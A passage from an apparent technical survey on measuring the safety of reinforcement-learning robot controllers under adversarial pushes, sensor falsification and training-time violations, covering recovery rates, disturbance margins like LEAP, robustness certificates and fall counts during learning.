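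Recent humanoid tests differ in both the push and the definition of success. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tests a learned controller on the same model of robot as Kim and colleagues. Impulse in this table is force multiplied by time:

| Test | Push | Impulse (newton-seconds) | Counts as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, final comparison | 50–80 newtons for 0.2 s | 10–16 | No fall, and standing almost still for the last 0.5 s |
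| *P-BFM* | 50–200 newtons for 0.2 s | 10–40 | Heading and horizontal speed on target within 3 or 5 s |
| *RecoverFormer* | 50–300 newtons for 0.1 s | 5–30 | Tilt never above 45 degrees, and stable standing within 10 s |

The 300-newton push has the largest force but a smaller impulse than the 200-newton push, which lasts twice as long. Force alone is therefore a poor way to compare these tests.

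*RecoverFormer*'s robot recovered from every push of up to 100 newtons and from more than 68% of pushes at 250 to 300 newtons. However, a 100-newton push tilted its torso by only about 7 degrees, so it would not count as an entry into a danger zone that started at 20 degrees. *P-BFM* likewise counts a robot that never lost its heading as a success, and warns against reading its score as a general fall-recovery rate. Both scores are shares of all pushes, whereas the recovery rate defined above is a share of entries into danger.

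The direction of the push also matters. In *LocoWM* (2026), robots walking while holding a payload withstood larger pushes from the side than from the front or back. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cut a humanoid's recovery time by 47.9% compared with the strongest alternative, averaged over push directions. An average like this can hide one weak direction, and an adversary would always push from that direction.

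### Noticing the danger and responding to it

A safety filter can fail to protect the agent because its alarm comes too late or because its fallback policy responds badly. Kim and colleagues measured how much a late alarm matters by giving their controller the true force of each push after a chosen delay. They used 12 pushes near the limit of what the robot could withstand without stepping. The robot held its position in 10 of the 12 cases with no delay, 10 with a 10-millisecond delay, and 3 with a 20-millisecond delay.

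In a simplified model of a balancing body, the largest push that the robot can withstand without a step shrinks with the delay $L$ as

$$F_{\max}(L) = F_{\max}(0)\, e^{-\omega L},$$

where $\omega$ is 3.79 per second for this robot. A delay of 20 milliseconds therefore costs about 7% of the force. Because the test pushes were so close to the limit, even that small loss could turn most successes into failures.

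*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), a study of robot arms, separates detecting a failure from responding to it. In the main test, every method receives a signal when the disturbance occurs, so the result depends only on the response. In another version, the robot must detect the failure itself. Running both versions would show whether a filter needs better detection or a better fallback policy.

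Ju and colleagues measured the alarm separately. On flat ground, their critic predicted failures an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with 12 steps for SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. The 30-step average is longer than the 25-step horizon they recommend, so with that horizon some alarms would have come in states that the training data labelled as safe. Earlier alarms give the fallback policy more time but also interrupt the task more often.

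### Why the safer agent can have the lower recovery rate

Suppose an adversary attacks two agents in 100 episodes each:

| | Driven into danger | Recovered | Recovery rate | Ended unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 60 | 75% | 20 |
| Agent B | 10 | 4 | 40% | 6 |

Agent A has the higher recovery rate but ends unsafe more than three times as often. The share of unsafe episodes depends on both stages:

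$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) = \Pr(\text{enters danger}) \times (1 - \text{recovery rate}).$$

For A this is $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$, and for B it is $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$.

B might even be better at recovering. Suppose 10 of the 100 attacks are severe and the rest are mild. B resists all the mild attacks but enters danger in all 10 severe ones, and it recovers from 4. A enters danger in all 10 severe attacks and in 70 mild ones. If it recovers from 1 severe attack and 59 mild ones, its recovery rate is still 75%. But against the same severe attacks, A recovers 10% of the time and B 40%. B's overall rate is lower because it enters danger only in severe attacks.

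This selection effect also distorts recovery times and the cost accumulated during recovery, since an agent that often gets into mild danger will have many quick, low-cost recoveries. Statistical matching can only partly correct for it. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, matched runs by task and by when the error occurred, but concluded that its data still could not be used to rank the agents' general ability to recover.

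### Starting every agent from the same dangerous states

The remedy is to start all the agents from the same set of dangerous states and count how often each recovers. A tester can collect these states by running the adversary against every agent and saving the simulator's full state, including speeds, each time an agent enters the danger zone. The set should include the same number of states from each agent, because the dangerous states one agent typically enters may be unusually easy or hard for another to recover from. A policy with memory also needs a plausible history for each state.

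Similarly, the robot benchmark in *RePO-VLA* (2026) applies a fixed disturbance at a set point in the task and starts scoring recovery only after checking that the robot is in a bad state. An agent therefore gains no advantage from being better at the earlier part of the task.

A test that starts every agent from the same states measures how well each agent recovers, but not how well it avoids danger. Evaluators should therefore still report the share of attacks that drive each agent into danger, along with the share of episodes that end unsafe.

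The set of starting states must also exclude irrecoverable ones, because failures from them are not evidence against the agent. If 30 of 100 starting states are irrecoverable, an agent that scores 63% has recovered from 90% of the states where recovery was possible. Scores from two tests are not comparable if the tests have different shares of irrecoverable states.

Where an exact solution exists, the robust safe set identifies the recoverable states, but its disturbance bound has to match the test. For example, the robot that starts braking 1.2 metres from a wall is guaranteed to stop in time only if the push ends, so this is a fair starting state for a push-and-release test but not for one in which the adversary keeps pushing.

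In larger systems, we have to estimate which states are recoverable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call irrecoverable states dead ends and assume that failure always follows within $H$ steps. For a deterministic environment where a violation costs 1 and ends the episode, they prove that the best recovery policy has an expected discounted cost of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ from a dead end and zero from any other state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 25$, the lower bound is 0.79, so a threshold between 0 and 0.79 separates the two kinds of state. A learned critic separates them less sharply because both the critic and its recovery policy are imperfect.

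The test results also provide evidence about which states are recoverable. If any agent recovers from a state, that state is recoverable, at least when the environment has no randomness. States from which every agent fails may be unrecoverable, and a tester can report them separately. Leaving them out does not change the ranking, because every agent scored zero on them.

### Oscillation between the task and fallback policies

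An agent can also leave the danger zone repeatedly without making progress. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a simulated robot with an obstacle directly between it and its target. The task and recovery policies drive the robot back and forth at the edge of the zone, sometimes even after both have finished training.

They call this the "adversarial phenomenon", although no outside adversary is involved. To reduce it, they gave the task policy extra reward for agreeing with the recovery policy in risky states. In tests with the recovery policy switched off, this training cut the cost per 1,000 steps from 8.0 to 4.3 in the better of two versions, while the reward fell only from 23.7 to 22.2. The task policy had learned to avoid danger better on its own, but these figures do not measure how often the robot still got stuck.

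Oscillation can inflate the recovery rate. If a robot enters and leaves the zone 49 times and crashes on the fiftieth entry, counting every entry gives a recovery rate of 98%. A hold time longer than one cycle prevents this, as does counting one outcome per push. The number of policy switches after each push is also worth reporting, because a robot that switches constantly may stay safe without making progress.

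Rahman and colleagues call such a loop a deadlock, and point out that it can be a useful temporary state for an expensive robot if an operator can rescue it. In the check mentioned earlier, they tested AdvEx-RL and its baselines on three navigation tasks at attack rates from 0% to 100%. They searched for repeating cycles with a 20-step look-ahead and found none in 100,000 test episodes.

This is good evidence that short loops were rare in the three navigation tasks, but the number of episodes makes it look stronger than it is. Most of the baselines have no separate fallback policy, so they could not enter this kind of loop. Replaced actions can also break up a loop that would otherwise continue, so the episodes without an attack are the most relevant. The detector's 20-step look-ahead can miss a slower cycle, such as a robot taking 50 steps to back away from an obstacle and return to it.

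## How much disturbance it takes to cause a failure

A robot that never falls under 20-newton pushes may fall every time at 30 newtons, so a score at one disturbance size shows little about how close the robot is to failing. A tester can instead increase the disturbance until the agent fails and report that level.

### Safety as the disturbance grows

Let $S(\varepsilon)$ be the safe-episode rate when the adversary can use disturbances of up to size $\varepsilon$. (The attack rate can take the place of size.) If the application requires a rate of at least $q$, the critical size is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which $S$ is at least $q$ there and at every smaller size. The area under the curve summarises the whole range:

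$$A = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} S(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

This is the safe-episode rate that the agent would have if every size from 0 to $\varepsilon_{\max}$ were equally likely. Both numbers depend on a choice by the tester, and when two curves cross, that choice can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose two walking robots have these safe-episode rates:

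| Push (newtons) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 100% | 99% | 96% | 60% | 10% |
| Robot B | 97% | 95% | 92% | 85% | 70% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives A the larger area under the curve up to 20 newtons (98.5% against 94.8%) and B the larger area up to 40 newtons (88.9% against 77.5%). At a required rate of 95%, the critical size is about 20 newtons for A and 10 for B. At 80%, it is 24 newtons for A and 33 for B. Because the ranking depends on the range and the required rate, the whole curve is worth publishing, along with the reason for choosing the range.

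Measured curves also cross. In one pole-balancing task in *Taming the Adversary*, a controller trained with randomly varied masses had a lower average cost than the study's new method when nothing pushed the pole (0.78 against 1.91), but a higher average cost under the largest force (53.6 against 34.1). These costs measure how well the controller balances the pole, not safety.

The tested range also has to include the disturbance size at which the agent fails. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the average safety cost on Car-Circle was already 81 at the smallest disturbance and 125 at the largest. With the cost limit of 5 that Liu and colleagues used, the critical size must be smaller than any size tested. On Car-Run, the cost rose from 1.9 to 257, so the critical size is within the tested range.

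Against a perfect adversary, the safe-episode rate cannot rise as the disturbance limit increases, because the adversary can still use smaller disturbances. If the measured rate rises by more than chance, that is a sign that the adversary missed better attacks. Total cost can also fall because crashes end episodes early. This happens on Drone-Circle, where the published cost curve stops at a disturbance size of 0.05, just before the cost falls.

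The critical disturbance size depends partly on the machine rather than its controller. *BRACE* (2026) derives a threshold from the dynamics, the safe set, a chosen barrier function and the actuator limit. Above this threshold, some states in the safe set have no permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition. In the paper's example, a robot can move at up to 2 units per second in any direction while a current carries it at 2.75 units per second. No controller can satisfy the condition directly upstream of an obstacle and within 0.375 units of it. The robot may still be safe if it plans a route that avoids that region.

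### The braking robot and the cheapest push

The size of a disturbance can be measured by its peak, its total over time or something in between, and an agent's weakest point depends on which measure the tester limits. The braking robot from the section on learned disturbances starts 1.2 metres from a wall at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Against a constant push $a$, it needs $2/(2-a)$ metres to stop, so it hits the wall only if the push exceeds 0.33 metres per second squared. At that strength, the robot takes 1.2 seconds to reach the wall, and the push adds up to 0.40 metres per second.

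One sharp push at the start needs less than half that total. It has to raise the speed by 0.19 metres per second, to $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 1.2} = 2.19$. Early pushes have more effect because the robot is still moving fast. An extra 0.1 metres per second adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance at 2 metres per second, but only 3 centimetres at 0.5.

An adversary that pays for half the square of its push, summed over time, does best with a push that starts fairly strong and fades:

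| Push that just reaches the wall | Peak (m/s²) | Total (m/s) | Squared effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, for 1.2 seconds | **0.33** | 0.40 | 0.067 |
| Only in the first tenth of a second | 2.0 | **0.20** | 0.20 |
| Fading to zero over 1.14 seconds | 0.51 | 0.29 | **0.049** |

The two kinds of bound can also rank states in opposite orders. A second robot, 0.1 metres from the wall and moving at 0.5 metres per second, withstands a constant push of up to 0.75, more than twice what the first robot can withstand, but a sharp push of 0.13 makes it crash. The first robot is therefore more vulnerable than the second under a limit on the push at each step, but less vulnerable under a limit on the total.

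Distance to the wall poorly predicts either limit. A robot standing still 0.3 metres from the wall, with its brakes ready, hits it only if given a sharp push of at least 1.10 metres per second. That is nearly six times the push needed to make the first robot hit the wall, even though the first robot is four times as far away.

### LEAP: the least effort that causes failure

So and colleagues turn the cheapest push into a general measure, the least-effort adversarial potential (LEAP). It assumes that a fixed fallback policy controls the machine, as full braking does in the example above. Then

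$$J(x) = \min_{d} \int_0^T \ell(d_t)\, dt,$$

where $x$ is the starting state, $T$ is the time at which the machine first enters the failure set, and $\ell$ is the price of a disturbance, such as its size or its square. If the fallback policy fails without any disturbance, $J$ is zero. If no disturbance can cause a failure, $J$ is infinite.

So and colleagues compare LEAP with a distance-based value for a simulated car with disturbed steering. Once the car is far enough from the obstacle, the distance-based value is about the same whether the car is approaching or has passed it. LEAP is much higher for the car that has passed, as it is for the four-legged robot that has almost passed a box.

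Designers can also use LEAP in a safety filter. They pick a limit $D$ on the total disturbance, and the filter hands control to the fallback policy whenever $J(x) \leq D$. If the machine starts with $J \geq D$ and the total disturbance stays below $D$, it cannot fail, because any failure would need a total disturbance of at least $D$ after the last handover.

For complex machines, So and colleagues estimate $J$ with reinforcement learning. An adversary learns to cause failures with as little effort as possible. The fallback policy then learns to avoid states where little effort is enough to cause a failure, and the adversary trains again against the final policy. One round was enough in all their experiments.

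They compared the resulting filter with others, including one that assumes a limit on the disturbance at each step. They ran each baseline at 40 settings, with 200 random seeds per setting. In the first task, a car had to reach a goal despite steering errors that each lasted about half a second. Among settings with at least 95% safe runs, LEAP reached the goal fastest as the noise grew. With 200 runs, a measured rate of 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate for some qualifying settings may have been slightly below 95%.

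In the second task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to cross 12 metres through five agents moving at 0.9 metres per second. The agents were sometimes briefly pushed towards the robot. LEAP gave the best combinations of safety and completed crossings. The per-step filter was not robust enough with a small assumed limit and made too little progress with a large one. In the third task, six agents swapped places while their motors responded late, a fault they had not encountered in training. LEAP again did best, although the per-step filter was competitive at moderate delays.

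In another test, a real Go2 robot had to visit four waypoints within 30 seconds while a small drone kept turning unexpectedly towards it. LEAP had the highest safety rate, followed by the per-step filter.

These results are good evidence that LEAP is a practical filter when disturbances are short and strong, the situation it suits best. They are weaker evidence about the accuracy of its effort estimates, because the tests used noise, brief pushes, delays and a wandering drone rather than a new adversary trained to find the attack that takes the least effort against each filter.

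### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

*Taming the Adversary* measures harm relative to effort instead of looking for the point of failure. Its cost-to-disturbance ratio is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \|d_t\|^2\right]},$$

where $c_t$ is a task cost that grows with the tilt of the pole, the cart's distance from the centre and the motor command. During training, the adversary tries to raise the ratio and the controller tries to lower it. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it pays the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. This discourages the huge disturbances that can make adversarial training unstable.

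The ratio is a flawed test score. Most controllers have some cost even without a disturbance, so the ratio grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero. For example, a controller whose cost is 1 regardless of the disturbance has a ratio of 1 when the squared disturbance totals 1, and 100 when it totals 0.01. Ratios are therefore comparable only between tests with similar amounts of disturbance. The study uses the ratio for training and judges the finished controllers by cost and falls.

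Those tests included forces beyond the training range. On a two-link pendulum, the adversary could push the upper link with a force of up to 5 during training. The test applied a constant force of up to 6, with 20 training seeds per method and 50 episodes per seed. The new method's controllers never fell at forces up to 2, and fell in 8% of episodes at 4 and 78% at 6. The five other methods in the main comparison fell in 54 to 100% of episodes at 4 and 87 to 100% at 6. If controllers must avoid falling in 90% of episodes, the new method's critical force is between 4 and 6, and the critical force of every other method is below 4. A test at 6 alone would have shown only a small difference between the new method and the others.

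The advantage did not carry over to an easier, one-link pendulum, where the adversary's force was limited to 2.5 during training. At a force of 6, training without disturbance gave a lower average cost than the new method (28.8 against 34.1).

A constant force is also fairly easy to withstand. The study does not present its sweep as a worst-case test, and a force that varied with the pendulum's motion might cause falls at a much lower peak strength.

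### An attack gives an upper bound and a certificate a lower one

A successful attack shows that the margin, the least disturbance that causes a failure, is at most the amount the attack used. If an attack fails, the margin could still be that small, because a better attack may exist. A tester who tried only constant pushes on the braking robot would report a margin of 0.40 metres per second in total, more than twice the true figure of 0.19. Testing with a weak adversary always errs by overestimating the margin, which makes the agent look more robust than it is.

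A robustness certificate is a proof that no disturbance below some size can cause a failure, so the margin is at least that size. For the braking robot, a proof for pushes of up to 0.30 at each step and a crash at 0.35 would together put the margin between 0.30 and 0.35. LEAP's exact value would be a certificate for its fallback policy, but So and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not automatically extend to the learned estimate, which can be too high if the adversary missed an attack that needs only a small disturbance.

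### Certificates for false sensor readings

The certificates that work for the widest range of agents come from policy smoothing. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading, which blurs the effect of any false reading. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, use the following guarantee. If the noisy agent achieves a certain return with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

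$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ limits the total falsification over an episode, measured as the square root of the summed squares. In principle, the same formula covers safety if the return is 1 for an episode without a violation and 0 otherwise.

The guarantee weakens quickly as $\tau$ grows relative to $\sigma$. If an agent stays safe in all of 10,000 noisy runs, the confidence bound that Wang and colleagues use gives a $p$ of 98.6% at 95% confidence. The guaranteed safe-episode rate is then 88% for $\tau = \sigma$, 58% for $\tau = 2\sigma$ and 21% for $\tau = 3\sigma$. An error of 0.05 in one reading at each of 200 steps gives $\tau = 0.71$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the guaranteed rate is only about 9%, although the agent may do far better in practice.

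More noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the agent worse at its task. Wang and colleagues train agents to improve this trade-off and achieve up to twice the guaranteed return of earlier methods. Their work covers agents that choose from a short list of actions, so it excludes most robot controllers.

The reward certificate by Li and colleagues, which also accounts for variation, has a similar scale. They computed it for a simulated lunar lander, a cart-pole and a machine-maintenance problem. Their proof assumes that the adversary falsifies only the first reading, so as stated it does not cover a sensor that drifts throughout the episode. Training the agent to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed reward, but too much caution lowered it again.

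### Certificates for physical disturbances

Proofs about pushes and other physical disturbances require a mathematical model of the machine. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) look for a region of states where they can prove that, from every state in the region, any disturbance within the per-step bound leads to a next state that is also in the region. If the region contains no failure states, a machine that starts inside it will never fail under these disturbances. In two simulated examples, they certified regions up to 78 times as large as those from a matrix-inequality method that they derived for comparison.

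The program alpha-beta-CROWN does the checking. For each box of states, it computes a linear function that never exceeds the quantity it has to prove positive (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). If the function's lowest value in the box is positive, the proof for that box is complete. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel.

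The number of boxes limits the size of machine the program can handle, much as the number of grid points does for exact solvers. The program saves work by splitting boxes only where it has to. Even so, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which tests certificates under disturbance on six systems, concludes that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

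In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran their verifier, CLIPPER, and five others on 12 standard problems in which a neural network controls a machine for 10 to 50 steps. The required property is true in eight of these problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six, more than any other tool. None of the tools could prove the property for a drone with 12 state variables or for a docking spacecraft with four. The largest system with a proof had six state variables. Almost all the problems included no disturbance, and the only proved one that did was a car model whose acceleration could be off by up to 0.0001.

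Camera images make the task even harder. Akinwande and colleagues also studied a car that must make an emergency stop before an obstacle, with a neural network generating the images. Earlier work had divided the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 open. For 1,105 of the settled cells, a simple calculation of stopping distance was enough, with no analysis of the neural network.

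The simulated four-legged robots described earlier have 36 state variables, six times as many as the largest system CLIPPER certified. For systems with that many variables, testers usually have only an upper bound on the disturbance needed to cause a failure, taken from the best attack they found. They should report it as "at most" that amount.

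## Measuring safety while the agent is still learning

The tests described so far measure a finished policy, so they do not count violations during learning. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that has no safety measures. The runner fell an average of 3,899 times per training run. Their own method, SafeExplorer, earned a similar reward with about 15 falls.

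A fall in a simulator only requires a reset, but a fall on a real robot can break the hardware or injure a bystander. Safety violations during training therefore matter when the agent learns on the real robot or keeps adapting after developers transfer it from a simulator. They matter little if the agent learns only in simulation and its policy is frozen before deployment. Nearly all published counts of training violations come from simulators, as a proxy for what the same training would do to real hardware.

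### Totals over the whole of training

Suppose training has $M$ episodes, and episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps with a total safety cost of $C_i$. The two simplest scores are

$$\text{cumulative violations} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[C_i > 0], \qquad \text{average training cost} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

The first measure suits violations that end the episode, such as falls. If an episode continues after a violation, a tester can count unsafe steps instead. For an agent with a cost budget $d$, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds $d$.

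Another option is to add up the amounts by which episodes exceed the cost budget, $\sum_i \max(0, C_i - d)$, where $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$ and $d$ is the budget. The maximum keeps episodes under budget from cancelling out those over it. With a budget of 25, two episodes with costs of 10 and 40 average 25, but their total excess is 15. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, reports constraint violations during training as well as the cost of the final policy.

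A total should cover every phase of learning. SafeExplorer has a recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its upright posture, and the region grows as training proceeds. The recovery policy also had to learn, and it fell while doing so. These are average falls per run over ten runs, with the recovery policy's own falls listed separately:

| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Recovery policy's own training | Reduction without those falls | Reduction with them |
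|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 (four-legged) | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

Daneshmand and colleagues point out that the recovery policy can learn in a simulator or a protective rig, and that many training runs can share it. The larger reductions are the fair ones to use in that case, but the smaller ones are fairer if the recovery policy has to learn on the unprotected robot.

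A low total can also mean that the agent learned very little. When the safe region stayed small throughout training, the Ant fell only 4 times but earned a reward of 990, compared with 2,698 when the region grew. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore also report falls-to-success, the number of falls before the reward reaches a set level and stays there for a while. A run that never does this counts as unsolved, however few falls it had. On the Ant, SafeExplorer reached the level in all ten runs, typically after 24 falls, while none of the five alternatives in the main comparison reached it. Since SafeExplorer's average total was 866, most of its falls probably came after the robot had learned the task, while the safe region was still growing. Falls-to-success does not count those later falls, so it cannot replace the total.

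All these counts measure the policy and its recovery policy together. At the end of training on the Go1, the recovery policy still controlled about 5% of the steps. With the recovery policy switched off, the robot fell 0.39 times per episode.

### Safety in successive windows

A total does not show when the violations happened. The safe-episode rate over the latest $w$ training episodes does:

$$S_w(k) = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{i=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0].$$

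Suppose one agent has a violation in 60 of its first 100 episodes and in 1 of every 100 after that. After 1,000 episodes, its overall violation rate is 6.9%, but its rate over the latest window of 100 episodes is 1%. A second agent has no violations for 900 episodes, then has violations in 60 of the last 100. Its overall rate is lower, at 6.0%, but its rate in the latest window is 60%, a clear sign that something has gone wrong. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots both kinds of rate and uses the windowed rate to show short bursts of violations when the agent meets unfamiliar conditions.

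*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) measures the rate at which training episodes reach the goal without breaking a constraint, averaged over 20,000 steps, so an agent that stays safe by standing still scores zero.

The choice of measurement window can also hide the dangerous part of training. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training epochs whose average cost exceeds the limit, but starts counting after 30% of the training budget. That is reasonable for checking whether learning settles down, but for a robot learning on real hardware, it omits the period when the policy is least trained. The study also measures how many epochs average cost takes to return to an acceptable level after a violation starts. This is the recovery time of the learning process, not the time the robot takes to recover from a push.

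### The longest run of unsafe steps

Suppose two 50-step training episodes each contain 12 unsafe steps. In the first, the robot enters a forbidden zone once and stays for all 12. In the second, it touches the edge of the zone four times, for 3 steps each time. Both episodes have a cost of 12 and a cost rate of 0.24, but the longest unsafe run is 12 steps (24% of the episode) in the first and 3 steps (6%) in the second.

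Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, built a measure on this difference. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that brief contact with the boundary is more useful to the agent because it learns where the boundary is. If $m_\tau$ is the longest unsafe run in episode $\tau$ and $\ell_\tau$ is the episode's length, the score is

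$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{\ell_\tau}\right],$$

where $D$ is a batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates. The name stands for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training, and their published figures average only the worst 10% of batches.

In one of their tasks, an agent gets more reward the closer it comes to the centre of a forbidden circle, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Two algorithms had the same average training cost on its hardest level. One was CPO, and the other was WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the cost of bad outcomes instead of the average cost:

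| | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Average training cost per step | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cost of the final policy (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |

In the last third of training, WCSAC's worst excursions lasted about 25 steps and CPO's about 10. But WCSAC's final policy was almost perfectly safe, while CPO's exceeded the limit. Someone who only needs a safe final policy would pick WCSAC, and someone training on a real machine might prefer CPO's shorter excursions. The ranking is tentative because the figures average only three seeds. The comparison also puts CPO at a disadvantage, because it collects ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collects one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode.

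An unsafe agent can score well on EMCC, as Eckel and colleagues point out. TRPO-Lagrangian had the best score in the last third, 0.19, because it had stopped exploring and drove through the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Its final policy had a cost of 9. EMCC also adds no information when a violation ends the episode, since every run of unsafe steps is then one step long, so it would not help to compare the falls in the first table.

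### Three tests that involve an adversary

Papers use phrases such as "cost under attack" for three different experiments:

| Test | When the adversary acts | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary during training | While the agent learns | How much harm learning does under attack |
| Checkpoint test | Against frozen copies saved during training | How robustness develops |
| Final test after adversarial training | Against the finished policy | Whether training with an adversary worked |

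*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the first. An adversary pushes on a simulated robot's torso within a fixed bound. Every algorithm compared trains against such an adversary, and the study tracks the cost per episode throughout. If the adversary is also learning, a falling cost curve in this kind of test may mean that the agent has become safer or that the adversary has become worse at attacking it.

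A checkpoint test avoids this by freezing the agent. The DeepMind humanoid study described in the first section did something similar when it evaluated 50 versions from different points in training. The agent does not learn from the attacked episodes, so they do not belong in the training total. Using one adversary for all the checkpoints makes the results easy to compare, but that adversary may exploit the weaknesses of only some of them. Training a new adversary for each checkpoint is fairer but takes much more computing time.

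The main choice in the final test is which adversary to use. Xu and colleagues, who study sensor errors that build up over time, tested agents with no attack and with four kinds of attack. The agent trained against a maximum-cost attacker consistently had the lowest cost against that attacker, but its cost stayed relatively high under errors linked over time, which it had not faced in training.

### What the action-noise results for SafeExplorer can show

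Daneshmand and colleagues also retrained SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise added to every action, including those of the recovery policy. This resembles the first kind of test, but with random noise in place of an adversary. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
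| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

(The count without noise is 164 here and 15 in the earlier table because these runs let the robot move further from upright before the recovery policy stepped in.)

The standard deviation without noise is larger than the mean. Because the number of falls cannot be negative, this means that a few runs had most of the falls, and at least one of the ten must have had about 400 or more. With so much spread, the difference between 164 and 182 is no evidence of an effect. The rise to 388 suggests an effect but is not conclusive, since a 95% interval for the increase runs from about −40 to 490 falls. The interval is rough because the counts are so skewed.

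Daneshmand and colleagues also ran two batches of ten seeds each with identical settings, using the narrower safe region and no noise. One batch averaged 15 falls and the other 33. If results can differ by a factor of about two under identical settings, a factor of 2.4 between noise levels is weak evidence.

Other results in the table give stronger evidence of harm. At noise of 0.10, the loss of reward is several times its standard error. At 0.20, falls rose tenfold and the method had plainly broken down. Noise of 0.10 seems to have made learning worse, and probably less safe, but ten runs are too few to estimate precisely by how much. Publishing the fall count for each run would help more than a mean and standard deviation. These results do not show how a fully trained SafeExplorer agent copes with noise it did not encounter in training.

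### The price of training against an adversary

Training an agent against an adversary may make it safer in the end but cause more safety violations while it learns. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*. They used five simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, and allowed 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Their adversary learned to maximise the safety cost, and randomly replaced the agent's action with its own on 10% or 5% of training steps.

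The comparison method does not disturb the robot while it collects data. For each recorded step, a network generates a slightly worse next state, altered by 2% on average, and the critics learn from that state. These changes are called optimal transport perturbations, after the mathematical measure of distance that limits them.

The final tests changed the simulated environment and had no adversary. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe learning:

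| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversary on 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary on 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Imagined worse outcomes | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

The stronger adversary produced the safest policies on the two four-legged tasks, with almost no cost in the final tests, but it also caused the highest cost during training on those tasks. It was the only robust method with a lower average reward than standard safe learning. Halving the attack rate restored the reward but lost some of the safety. The imagined outcomes did better than the adversary on the other three tasks and had the lowest training cost overall.

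This is a good argument against using a real adversary when learning on hardware, at least when a virtual one does about as well. But the evidence has two gaps. Queeney and colleagues plot the final training cost, which leaves out the early part of learning. The final tests also included no adversary, so the results of 87% and 88% may not stay this close under attack. In simulation, the extra training cost does no harm, so the choice can depend on the final policy alone.

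### What the RHC-UCRL bounds guarantee

A training run shows only how many violations happened in that run. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) proves limits on violations in advance for an algorithm called RHC-UCRL, and these limits hold with high probability. The agent does not know the physics at the start. Before each episode $t$, the algorithm uses its current model to choose a policy $\pi_t$ for the agent and a policy $\mu_t$ for an adversary. The agent and adversary then play the episode.

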